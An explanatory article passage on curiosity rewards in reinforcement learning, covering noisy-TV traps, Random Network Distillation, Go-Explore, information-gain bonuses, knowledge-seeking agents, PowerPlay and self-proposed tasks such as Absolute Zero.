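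Many agents raised their game scores anyway. In Super Mario Bros., one agent reached 11 levels. Scores probably rose because people design games so that a player who does well usually gets to see something new. Dying sends the player back to the start, which the world model already predicts well, so a curious agent learns to avoid death without any penalty for it. The study did not treat "game over" as the end of the agent's rewards, because cutting off all future curiosity reward at death would have given the agent information about the task.

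The results for Pong show the limits of this agreement between curiosity and score. When curious agents controlled both paddles, they learned to keep the ball in play rather than try to win points, and their rallies eventually became so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

### The noisy-TV problem

The same study put a television in a maze. One of the agent's actions changed the channel to a random picture. The agent earned an external reward for reaching the end of the maze.

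The television traps the agent because its reward never declines. Suppose the maze has 50 rooms and the reward equals the prediction error. The first visit to a room yields 1 and each further visit yields half as much as the last, so a room can yield at most 2 in total and the whole maze 100. Every press of the television's button yields 0.25, because the world model cannot learn to predict a random picture. At first the agent does better by exploring, since a new room yields four times as much as a press. As the rooms become familiar, their rewards fall below 0.25, and the controller learns to press the button instead. After 400 presses, the television has yielded as much as the entire maze ever could, and pressing the button still yields more than revisiting a room.

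In the experiment, the television slowed learning drastically, but some agents consistently reached the end of the maze when training ran for long enough.

The features of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module had filtered out the static in Doom, but they did not solve this problem because they can keep noise that the agent's own actions produce. The agent cannot influence static, so static does not help the inverse model infer which action the agent took. A new picture on the television does help, because it is evidence that the agent pressed the button. Training the inverse model can therefore lead the encoder to represent the screen, which the forward model then has to predict.

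Caron and colleagues point out that adding an intrinsic reward to an external one changes the problem the agent is solving, so a bonus that never fades may keep even a fully trained policy from the best solution to the original task. Reducing the bonus on a fixed schedule would limit the damage, but it would also reduce the bonus for places the agent has not yet found.

### Random Network Distillation

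*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the necessary information or capacity, or its training may have failed to find the best fit. A novelty bonus should respond only to the shortage of examples, but an ordinary forward model's error can come from any of the four.

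Their solution is to give the agent an artificial prediction problem with a fixed answer. A target network f, with random weights that never change, converts each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the reward:

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The target network's outputs are meaningless, but predicting them gives a measure of novelty. The predictor becomes accurate only on observations similar to those it has trained on, so its error is high for unfamiliar ones. The target always gives the same output for the same image, which removes randomness from the prediction problem. The target is also a type of network that the predictor could, in principle, copy exactly.

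If training produced a perfect copy of the target network, the error would be zero everywhere, including in places the agent had never visited. Burda and colleagues tested for this problem with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on new examples of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples rose, so ordinary training did not generalise well enough to eliminate the novelty signal.

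With this reward, a coin soon stops producing a bonus because both faces are familiar, and so does a television with a limited set of pictures. Static that never repeats is less clear-cut because each screen is technically a new image, so the bonus disappears only if the predictor generalises from earlier static to later static.

Burda and colleagues also counted the two kinds of reward over different time spans. The external return stops at "game over", but the curiosity return continues into the next game, because a discovery earns curiosity reward whichever game it happens in. If the external return also continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die deliberately and repeat this forever. One part of the network therefore estimates future external reward, another estimates future curiosity reward, and the agent acts on the sum.

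### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

Most experiments in "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" ran for 1.97 billion frames, about a year of play at 60 frames per second. Without external reward, agents regularly found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. They picked up keys because keys open doors to new rooms. Their scores did not stay high because they stopped interacting with objects once the interactions became repetitive.

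The table below shows the average final scores on six difficult games with both rewards. The third column gives the scores for a version that replaces the fixed target with a forward model, which predicts the random features of the next image.

| Game | Random Network Distillation | Forward-model error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
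| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The pseudo-count agent had the best previous average score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's memory, at 3,700. Random Network Distillation more than doubled that score and beat the human average. On Gravitar, though, even the agent without a bonus beat the human average, and on the last three games every agent scored far below it.

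The forward-model agent scored only 400 points because of an unintended noisy-TV problem. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a standard measure to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent at the edge of a room therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. The two rooms looked quite different, so the prediction error was large every time, and the agent kept moving back and forth between them. Random Network Distillation gave no lasting reward for this because both rooms were familiar.

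Scores on this game vary a lot between runs. Burda and colleagues got very different results when they repeated their best setting for one type of network with ten random seeds instead of five. Part of the reason may be that one early choice, such as leaving the first room to the left or the right, has a large effect on the final score. In larger experiments with 1,024 copies running in parallel, the average score reached 10,070. In another experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms, completed the level once and scored 17,500.

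Once the agent had collected all the external reward it could reliably get, it often settled into dangerous behaviour, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent rarely experiences such moments because they are hard to reach, so their bonus stays high.

The agent also failed to plan over long periods. The first level has six doors and four keys, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach that room, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The curiosity reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh this loss, and the agent completed the level only when it happened to have the right keys left.

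### Returning to promising places

A fading bonus can also keep an agent from returning to a partly explored area, even in an environment without noise. Suppose one corridor leads west and another leads east. The agent explores the first thirty rooms to the west, using up their bonus, then happens to turn east and spends a long time there. When it has explored everything in the east, unexplored rooms remain beyond the thirtieth room in the west, but the rooms on the way to them no longer give any bonus. By then the controller may also have forgotten the route, because its network has been learning other things.

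Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment in *Go-Explore*. They also describe a related problem, derailment, in which an agent tries to return to a promising place but its exploratory moves throw it off course. If a route takes 600 steps and each step has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal random move, the agent arrives about once in 400 attempts.

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) addresses detachment by making part of the bonus return in every episode. The agent keeps a memory of what it has seen in the current episode and erases it when the next one begins. Its reward is roughly

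r_int = (1/√n) × m,

where n is the number of similar observations in the current episode. The multiplier m lies between 1 and 5 and depends on how large the Random Network Distillation error is compared with its usual level. A room that the agent has crossed 10,000 times in its life would have a bonus of 0.01 under a lifetime count. Here its first crossing in each episode still earns about 1, so the way to the frontier keeps its value, and a room that is new to the agent can earn up to five times as much. The agent judges similarity with features trained in the same way as those of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which keeps uncontrollable noise from looking new.

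A bonus that never disappears would normally keep distracting the agent from its task. *Never Give Up* therefore trains a family of policies that give the bonus different weights. One policy gives it no weight and uses the others' discoveries to learn how to collect external reward. The method averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where earlier agents without demonstrations or hand-designed features had not scored above zero.

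*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) adds a mechanism that chooses which policy in the family to run, based on each one's recent external reward. This lets the agent explore heavily in one game and hardly at all in another. Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate the two kinds of future reward, which makes learning more stable. It was the first learning agent to exceed the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection, though it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or 42 years of play. Its main achievement was to do well on every game with one design, since its score of about 9,350 on Montezuma's Revenge was no better than that of the largest experiments with Random Network Distillation.

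Go-Explore keeps a record of the places it has visited instead of using a curiosity reward. It shrinks each frame to a tiny greyscale image, treats frames with the same tiny image as one place, and stores the best route to each place. It then picks a stored place, favouring those it has seldom chosen, returns there without exploring on the way, and takes random actions from there. It adds any new places to the record so that the agent cannot forget them. After finding a high-scoring route, it trains a policy that can follow the route despite random disturbances.

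This method averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and over 650,000 with built-in knowledge of the game, such as the agent's position and room. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because the original Go-Explore returned to a place by loading a saved emulator state. A physical robot cannot do this, but a later version, in *First return, then explore* (2021), trains a policy to travel back to the chosen place instead.

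### Hard exploration since 2020

After these results, average human scores on Atari were no longer a useful target for exploration methods. Some later work focused on reducing the amount of play agents needed for training. *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (Kapturowski and colleagues, 2022) modified Agent57 to pass the human score on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

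Researchers still use Montezuma's Revenge, but sometimes to study questions other than exploration bonuses. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) uses the game to study how a pretrained agent loses skills during further training, with a Random Network Distillation bonus as a standard part of the agent.

Researchers are still working on how agents can find rare rewards with little data. In 2025 Caron and colleagues tested agents that plan ahead using estimates of what they could learn, and reported that these agents outperformed the comparison methods in environments with sparse rewards and in purely exploratory tasks. They list prediction error and visit counts among the popular kinds of bonus, and their main criticism is a long-standing one, that such bonuses can fail to distinguish what an agent hasn't yet learned from random noise.

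Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) object in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* that researchers usually judge intrinsic rewards by performance on very specific tasks. They trained a simulated fruit fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards, including the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, Random Network Distillation and Never Give Up, and no external reward. They compared its movements and the activity of its network with recordings from real flies. A method that rewards the agent for developing distinguishable behaviours produced the closest match, ahead of all the prediction-error and novelty rewards. However, the comparison measures resemblance to a fly, so a reward could score badly even if it led an agent to explore a maze more efficiently than any fly.

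## Reward for learning progress and information gain

Prediction error stays high wherever the world is random, and a visit count rises whether or not the agent learns anything. A curiosity reward can avoid both problems by measuring how much the agent's predictions improve or its beliefs change. This is hard to do without a lot of computation. For example, Schmidhuber's compression progress requires two passes over the agent's whole history.

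### Schmidhuber's 1991 system

Schmidhuber wanted his 1991 agent to avoid two kinds of wasted effort. An agent can waste time in places that its world model already predicts well, and it can waste time in places where the model is unlikely to improve. His 1990 agent avoided only the first kind. The new design added a second network, the confidence module, which receives the same input as the world model and learns to estimate how large the forecast's error will be. After each step both networks train, and the confidence module produces a new estimate for the same situation. The curiosity reward is the drop in estimated error:

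r_int = (estimate before training) − (estimate after training).

If the estimated error for pushing a ball falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the agent earns 0.05. For a slot machine with random results, the estimate settles at the average error and the reward then averages zero. While the confidence module is still learning, the agent can earn some reward without its forecasts improving. If the module starts with an estimate of 0.9 for a slot machine whose true average error is 0.5, the agent collects 0.4 in total as the estimate falls. It can collect this only once, so it does not get stuck on the machine.

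In a second version, which needs no error estimate, a network H learns to predict how training on the current situation will change the world model's output, and the reward is the size of the predicted change. Suppose the world model forecasts a coin toss as 0.5, where 1 means heads and 0 means tails, and moves a tenth of the way towards each result. Heads moves the forecast to 0.55 and tails to 0.45. H learns slowly, so it learns to predict the average change, which is zero. If a button always turns on a light and the first forecast is again 0.5, every press moves the forecast in the same direction, by 0.05 the first time and 0.045 the second. H therefore predicts a change, and the agent keeps pressing until the forecast is nearly right.

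Schmidhuber tested the confidence-module design in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, where some reactions to the agent's actions were fixed and others random. The agent learned through Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. The agent soon concentrated on the states where its forecasts could improve, so its error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search. However, random search is a weak baseline, and Schmidhuber reported no comparison with the 1990 agent.

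### Progress in separate regions

An agent could also compare its recent errors with its earlier ones, but then a change of situation can look like learning. For example, a robot that keeps driving into a wall at speed and bouncing off unpredictably might have an average error of 0.9. When it stops moving, its error drops to 0.05. If its reward is the fall in average error, it receives 0.85 without having learned anything, and it can get the same reward again by hitting the wall for a while and then stopping.

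Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner addressed this in 2007 with Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a system that steers a robot towards the situations where it is making the most learning progress. The robot sorts its experience into regions of similar situations and tracks its errors separately in each. With invented numbers, its records might look like this:

| Region | Earlier error | Recent error | Progress |
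|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into the wall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Standing still | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pushing a ball gently | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

This robot would push the ball until its error levelled off and then move to whichever region showed the fastest improvement. It would tend to practise easy skills before hard ones, without a designer having to order them. Its success depends heavily on how the regions are divided. A region that contains both the ball and the wall mixes learnable results with noise, while a very small region holds too few observations to reveal a trend.

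### Information gain and the coin

Better predictions and changes in belief are both signs of learning. In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) studied how an agent can learn the statistics of a partly random environment as fast as possible. They argued that, in theory, it should choose the action sequences with the highest expected information gain. Their agent's reward is the divergence between its models of the environment before and after an observation.

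The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If θ stands for an unknown property of the world, the gain is

Σ new(θ) log₂ [ new(θ) / old(θ) ],

where old(θ) and new(θ) are the probabilities that the agent gives to each value of θ before and after the observation. An observation that leaves every probability unchanged has a gain of zero. When θ can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the sum.

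Take a coin whose probability of heads, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1, and an agent that starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it considers all values equally likely. The first toss comes up heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's belief in each value by θ and rescales the result, so a flat density of 1 becomes a density of 2θ. The information gain is

∫ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits,

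with the integral running from 0 to 1. Tails would have brought the same gain. The surprise was 1 bit, since the agent had given heads a probability of one half.

After one head, the agent gives a second head a probability of two thirds. The gain is 0.10 bits if the next toss is heads and 0.38 bits if it is tails, so the agent can learn more from this toss than from the one before. The expected gain still drops, to 0.20 bits, and it continues to fall. The next table assumes that the coin has come up heads exactly half the time so far.

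| Tosses so far | Surprise of the next toss (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0007 |

If an agent starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, its total surprise is about 1,005 bits, but its final beliefs diverge from that prior by only 3.9 bits. An agent rewarded for information gain would soon get more reward elsewhere, so the coin does not create a noisy-TV problem.

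### Approximations for neural networks

The coin has one unknown property, while a neural world model may have millions of weights. Nobody can keep an exact probability distribution over all of them and update it after each observation. VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), a method from 2016, uses a simpler distribution that the program can update approximately, and rewards the agent for how much this distribution changes at each step. Caron and colleagues point out that updating beliefs about a large network's weights after every step takes a lot of computation. They also note that the agent learns how informative an observation was only after making it, so it cannot use the information gain to plan ahead.

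They recommend using the expected gain, which an agent can calculate before it acts:

expected gain = H(overall forecast) − average H(forecast if θ were known),

where H is entropy. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true dynamics. For the first toss of the coin these are 1 bit and 0.72 bits, and the difference is again 0.28.

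To apply this formula to neural networks, a designer can train several world models on the same data from different starting weights and treat them as a sample of the agent's possible beliefs. The expected gain then measures how much the models disagree. Suppose one model predicts a 90 per cent chance that a door will open and a second predicts 10 per cent. Their average forecast is 50 per cent, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits, so the agent has a reason to try the door. If both models predict 50 per cent, the average forecast is the same but the disagreement is zero.

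Rewarding the agent for the uncertainty of the overall forecast is simpler. According to Caron and colleagues, this works if every part of the environment is equally noisy, because differences in uncertainty then mainly reflect gaps in the agent's knowledge. If some places are noisier than others, this reward draws the agent to them even when it already has plenty of data about them. Rewarding disagreement between models avoids this problem but multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of models. It also fails when all the models make the same mistake, because the agent then gets no reward for visiting the place that would correct it.

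Because disagreement does not depend on an observation, the agent can also compute it for imagined events. Several methods published since 2019 use this to plan exploration. In the version by Caron and colleagues, the world models simulate many possible futures from the agent's current state. The program adds the disagreement at each imagined step to the external reward that the models predict, and trains the policy on these simulations. The agent can then head for a room it has never entered, whereas a reward computed afterward has no effect until the agent has entered the room by chance. Planning this way again requires more computation. Five models that simulate 100 futures of 20 steps make 10,000 forecasts per round of planning, compared with one forecast per real step for an agent rewarded for prediction error.

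γ-Progress is a cheaper way to measure learning progress. The agent keeps two copies of its world model, a current one and an older one that follows it slowly. At each update the older copy becomes γ times itself plus (1 − γ) times the current copy, with γ slightly below 1. The reward is the older copy's error on the latest observation minus the current copy's error. Both copies do equally badly on pure noise, so noise yields nothing on average. This requires only one extra model in memory, but the designer has to choose γ. If γ is too low, the two copies are nearly identical and the reward almost vanishes. If it is too high, the agent goes on earning reward for things it learned long ago.

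### Bonuses that fade once the dynamics are known

Prediction error persists in a noisy environment even as the agent learns, but Caron and colleagues proved in 2025 that a bonus for information gain converges to zero. They assume that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus bell-shaped (Gaussian) random noise, and that the agent's initial beliefs give some weight to functions close to the true one. The bonus shrinks because the agent's beliefs concentrate around the truth as observations accumulate. The values of states and actions then converge to those of the original task.

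The proof is about the long run, and the long run can be very long. For one standard type of model, Caron and colleagues show that the bonus shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and action, and α measures the smoothness of the true function. With α = 2 and two dimensions, the exponent is −1/3, and cutting the bonus to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data. With ten dimensions the exponent is −1/7, and the same reduction takes 10 million times as much. This rate applies to data gathered passively or at random, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better.

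A bonus can also fade too quickly. The coin's expected gain after n tosses is roughly 0.72/n bits, and the theory of visit counts shows that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee enough exploration. A bonus that converges to zero eventually stops interfering with the task, but the agent may not have found the best solution by then.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

Theorists have also studied agents that seek only knowledge and have unlimited computation. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) starts from a weakness in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI needs someone to supply its rewards, and it may settle for poor behaviour because its beliefs imply that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Orseau keeps AIXI's way of learning but replaces the external reward with the goal of exploring the world completely.

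This goal has two main definitions, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state side by side. Let ν be a possible environment, w(ν) the agent's current belief in it, and ξ the agent's overall forecast, which averages the forecasts of all environments by these weights. Let e be a sequence of observations up to the end of the agent's planning period. For a given policy, the entropy-seeking agent's value is

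−Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e), summed over e,

and the information-seeking agent's value is

Σ w(ν) ν(e) log₂ [ ν(e) / ξ(e) ], summed over ν and e.

The first is the expected surprise, and the second is the expected information gain. They differ by the average entropy of the individual environments, which is the amount of noise the agent expects. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, surprise can come only from ignorance, so the two definitions are identical if the agent considers only such environments.

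The entropy-seeking definition can fail even without noise. Leike and Hutter give an example with two possible environments, each of which may end at any step. Action α reveals which environment the agent is in but has only a 10 per cent chance of returning anything before the environment ends. Action β has a 50 per cent chance of returning an observation, which is the same in both environments. Putting these raw probabilities into the entropy formula gives α a score of 0.43 and β a score of 0.5, so the agent picks β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 solves the problem, and the definitions above assume this rescaling.

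Leike and Hutter report that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. This means that the value of each agent's behavior, measured in surprise or information rather than external reward, converges to the best achievable value. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, states the result for the information-seeking agent for environments in general, including random ones.

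In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI lacks this guarantee because it learns to predict only the results of its own behaviour. They also showed that their agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But some uncertainty remains however much the agent explores. In Aslanides's example, no observation made today can refute the hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue after next Tuesday.

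No real computer could run these agents exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy. Its answers eventually become correct and stay correct, but nobody can tell when this has happened. They also use information seeking to improve AIXI. Their agent builds on an earlier design called BayesExp, which calculates at each step how much it expects to learn. If this exceeds a threshold that gradually falls to zero, the agent explores for a while. Otherwise, it pursues external reward for one step. Under suitable discounting, the agent's average performance converges to the optimum in every computable environment, whereas AIXI's can fail to.

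### The noise source in AIXIjs

Aslanides built AIXIjs, a program that runs small versions of these agents in a web browser, and tested them in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. In one experiment, he put a noise source next to the starting position. It produced random observations from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything else in the maze, and thus more rewarding to an entropy-seeking agent. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the noise source and stopped exploring. The information-seeking agent left and explored the maze normally, because the noise did not change its beliefs.

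He had designed that maze to defeat entropy seeking, but entropy-seeking agents also had a milder problem in an ordinary maze, where the only source of randomness was a dispenser that gave a reward 75 per cent of the time. Aslanides compared the information-seeking agent with two entropy-seeking agents, one with reward −log ξ(e), as in the definition above, and one with the simpler reward −ξ(e). He tested each agent with two kinds of beliefs. In one version the agents were uncertain only about the dispenser's location, and in the other they had independent beliefs about every tile. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over 50 runs, of the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps.

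| Agent | Only the location unknown | Independent beliefs about each tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking, −ξ(e) | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking, −log ξ(e) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

When only the dispenser's location was unknown, the agents had nothing left to learn once they found it. The information-seeking agent then wandered at random because every action had zero value, while the entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser to observe its irregular payouts. When the agents instead held independent beliefs about each tile, finding the dispenser gave them no information about the other tiles, so the information-seeking agent went on to visit nearly all of them. A knowledge-seeking agent's exploration therefore depends heavily on which facts its designer leaves uncertain.

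Information seeking also required the most computation. In the worst case, its planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, because the agent recalculates the entropy of its beliefs at every imagined step. For an agent with ordinary rewards, planning time grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Planning is manageable with one hypothesis for each of 100 tiles, but a robot with a camera would need far more hypotheses.

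### Rewards from an in-context learner

Large sequence models might reduce the amount of training needed. An in-context learner adapts its predictions to the record it receives as input, without changing its weights. If it has trained on many environments, it can adapt to a new one by reading a record of it instead of training again. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) investigate whether such a model can supply curiosity rewards. They freeze the model and train a separate policy to choose actions. The reward may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to observations, but the program that computes it may hide any part of the record from the model.

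In June 2026 they proved that this cannot work in general decision processes. Even if the model makes perfect Bayesian forecasts, no reward calculated from a finite number of them equals the expected information gain in every environment whose changes are partly random and depend on the current state. For any proposed reward, they construct two environments in which the reward has the same average but the information gain differs, so the reward must be wrong in at least one of them.

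Surprise fails as a reward for learning because it includes noise as well as information gain. Classic learning progress compares an agent's predictions of an observation before and after learning from it, but an in-context learner cannot provide the second prediction. Once the observation is in its context, the model predicts what comes next, and there is no general way to make it predict the same transition again with its updated beliefs.

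Elmoznino and colleagues propose a third reward, which measures how much worse the model predicts everything after an observation when that observation is hidden from the record. Noise in the observation usually doesn't affect later predictions, so it earns no reward. But a robot in a lift that stops at random floors can predict the next camera image much better after seeing which floor it has reached, even if it already knows the whole building. The reward wrongly counts this as learning, and longer records do not remove the error.

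The error disappears in a narrower class of problems, where each result depends on the chosen action and on fixed unknown facts but not on the current state. Many scientific experiments have this form, as does the coin toss. Classic learning progress can be computed here because the program can use the model to calculate how likely the same action would be to produce the same result again. After one head, the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives a reward of 0.42 bits, more than the true gain of 0.28 bits. The third reward is too low. For the first toss, it averages 0.08 bits if one more toss follows, 0.22 if ten follow and 0.27 if a hundred follow. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that both rewards converge to the information gain, classic progress from above and theirs from below. Classic progress converges only as the gain itself falls to zero.

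They tested the rewards on three problems of this narrower kind. In the first, the policy chose where to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were noisier in some squares of a checkerboard than in others. Both learning-based rewards led to about the same accuracy as training directly on the accuracy of the final estimate, while the surprise reward drew the policy to the noisy squares and did worse than random choice. In the second, the standard version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, which has no noise, all the rewards worked well. When the researchers added an "evil" colour that scrambled part of any guess containing it, the policy trained on surprise again did worse than random guessing. They found a similar pattern in the third, Alchemy, a game about discovering how potions transform stones.

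These problems are small, and the in-context learners had trained on simulated examples of the same kind. Elmoznino and colleagues expect difficulties with larger systems. General-purpose language models often give probabilities that differ from ideal Bayesian ones, and a model trained on randomly chosen actions predicts less accurately when a curious policy chooses more informative ones. The program can also only calculate rewards at the end of each run, so the method does not yet suit an agent that learns continuously over one long lifetime.

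## Agents that invent their own tasks

The agents described so far choose what to observe, but someone else has usually built the game, the maze or the set of experiments. An agent might learn more if it could also set its own problems. Schmidhuber regards setting one's own problems as the mechanism of creativity. A creative agent produces a series of tasks and their solutions, and it could not solve each task before learning but can afterwards. It therefore needs a way to gauge its own abilities, or it will waste time on problems that are too easy or too hard.

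### A betting game between two programs

In 1997 Schmidhuber built a system in which two modules, called the left brain and the right brain, test each other. Both write programs in the same general-purpose language. Either module can propose a program as an experiment and bet intrinsic reward on the result. The other can reject the bet or accept it by predicting a different result. If it accepts, the system runs the experiment and transfers the loser's bet to the winner.

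Suppose the left brain's experiment squares an odd number and reports the remainder after division by 8. The left brain has learned that the answer is always 1 and bets on it. The right brain hasn't learned this, so it predicts 5 and loses. After a few losses it learns the pattern and rejects the bet, so the left brain must find something else that only it knows. Neither module can expect to gain by tossing a fair coin, since each would win half the time. Schmidhuber (2011) points out in *POWERPLAY* that running any experiment also takes time, which lowers the reward a module earns per unit of time. Both modules therefore look for surprises they can find quickly.

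The game does not need to measure learning progress directly, because what counts as new depends on what the opponent has already learned. In experiments, the modules' behaviour became more complex in several stages. But nothing in the design stopped them from forgetting one skill while learning another.

### PowerPlay

PowerPlay, which Schmidhuber introduced in 2011, makes the preservation of old skills a condition for learning new ones. The system has a solver, a program that can perform every task on a growing list. In each round, a search generates candidate programs and gives each one a limited time to do three things:

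1. Invent a task.
2. Modify the solver.
3. Show that the old solver fails at the new task, and that the modified solver succeeds at it and at every task on the list.

When a candidate does all three, the system adds the task to the list, adopts the modified solver and starts again. The search favours candidates that are short to describe and quick to check, so the simplest task is the one that takes the least computation to invent, solve and verify.

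Suppose the solver can sort lists of three numbers. Sorting another three numbers is not a valid new task if the same method already works on them. Sorting four numbers is valid if the solver fails at it. If the solver, once modified to sort four numbers, can sort lists of any length, then longer lists are no longer valid tasks and the system has to find a different kind of task. A valid task can also require the solver to do something it can already do, but with less time or memory, which is a form of compression progress.

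Schmidhuber argues that such a system cannot memorise trivial facts forever. It could at first store each one in an unused part of the solver without disturbing anything else, but storage eventually runs out. After that, the solver can take on new tasks only if the same code serves several of them. He expects many systems to start reusing code earlier, because a solution that builds on existing code is often quicker to find than one written from scratch.

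Checking old skills can take most of the computation. With 10,000 tasks on the list, testing every candidate on all of them would be slow. The system can instead record which parts of the solver each task uses. If a change affects a part that only twelve tasks use, the system needs to retest only those twelve. The search then favours changes that disturb few old skills. Schmidhuber reports that in early experiments a neural-network solver divided itself into modules.

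PowerPlay is also less ambitious than the theory of compression progress. It takes the easiest next step instead of maximising the expected sum of future rewards, so a long run of easy tasks can delay a hard but valuable one. It also grades each candidate only as a pass or a fail. Schmidhuber describes a more flexible variant that scores the solver by its length and running time, minus a reward for each task it solves. This variant accepts any change that lowers the score by at least a set amount, even if the solver loses a skill.

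### Progress in competence

An agent can also earn reward for getting better at a skill. This is competence progress, the version of learning progress that measures improvement in performance instead of prediction. Suppose that over its last few hundred attempts, a robot's success rate rose from 97 to 98 per cent at standing up and from 20 to 35 per cent at throwing a ball into a basket, but stayed at zero for juggling. The robot would practise throwing, because that is where it improved most.

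Competence is often easier to measure than the quality of a world model. A robot can learn to hit a basket without predicting how the leaves behind it will move, so this visual noise does not affect its reward. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes a 2007 design by Schembri and colleagues that uses this idea. Several "expert" policies learn to act, and a selector chooses which one controls the agent. During an exploratory "childhood", the selector's reward is the error in the chosen expert's estimate of its future reward. A large error suggests that the expert still has something to learn, so the selector gives it more practice.

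### Environments of suitable difficulty

Another approach is to have a program generate the agent's environment. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), from 2019, keeps a collection of simulated obstacle courses and pairs each with a walking agent that trains on it. It periodically alters a course, for instance by widening a gap, and keeps the new version only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. It also tries agents on each other's courses, because a skill learned on one may solve another. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as evolving agents and environments together, so that the challenges become harder and more varied.

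XLand, which DeepMind presented in 2021, generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. It filters candidate tasks by the agent's current results. Roughly, a task is suitable if the agent seldom scores very highly on it but usually does better than a simple comparison policy. This rules out games the agent has mastered and games in which its actions make no difference.

Both systems use difficulty as a stand-in for learning progress. Difficulty is easier to measure, because the program only has to let the agent attempt the task. This substitute fails on tasks of medium difficulty that depend on luck.

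### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to language models. One model writes small programming problems as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver. Training starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns the input 3 into the output 7. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the input and must predict the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. In an induction task, it gets several input-output pairs and a short description, and must write a program that also works on pairs it was not given. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answers, so nobody has to supply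 solutions.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate s over several attempts at the problem:

r_propose = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 |

If the solver makes five attempts at each problem, the proposer's average reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about a third of the time. The reward is one minus the solver's success rate, but it is zero if every attempt fails, as usually happens with nearly impossible problems. If p is the true chance of success, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁵. That is 0.04 for p = 0.01, 0.47 for p = 0.2 and 0.20 for p = 0.8, with a maximum of about 0.53 near p = 1/3.

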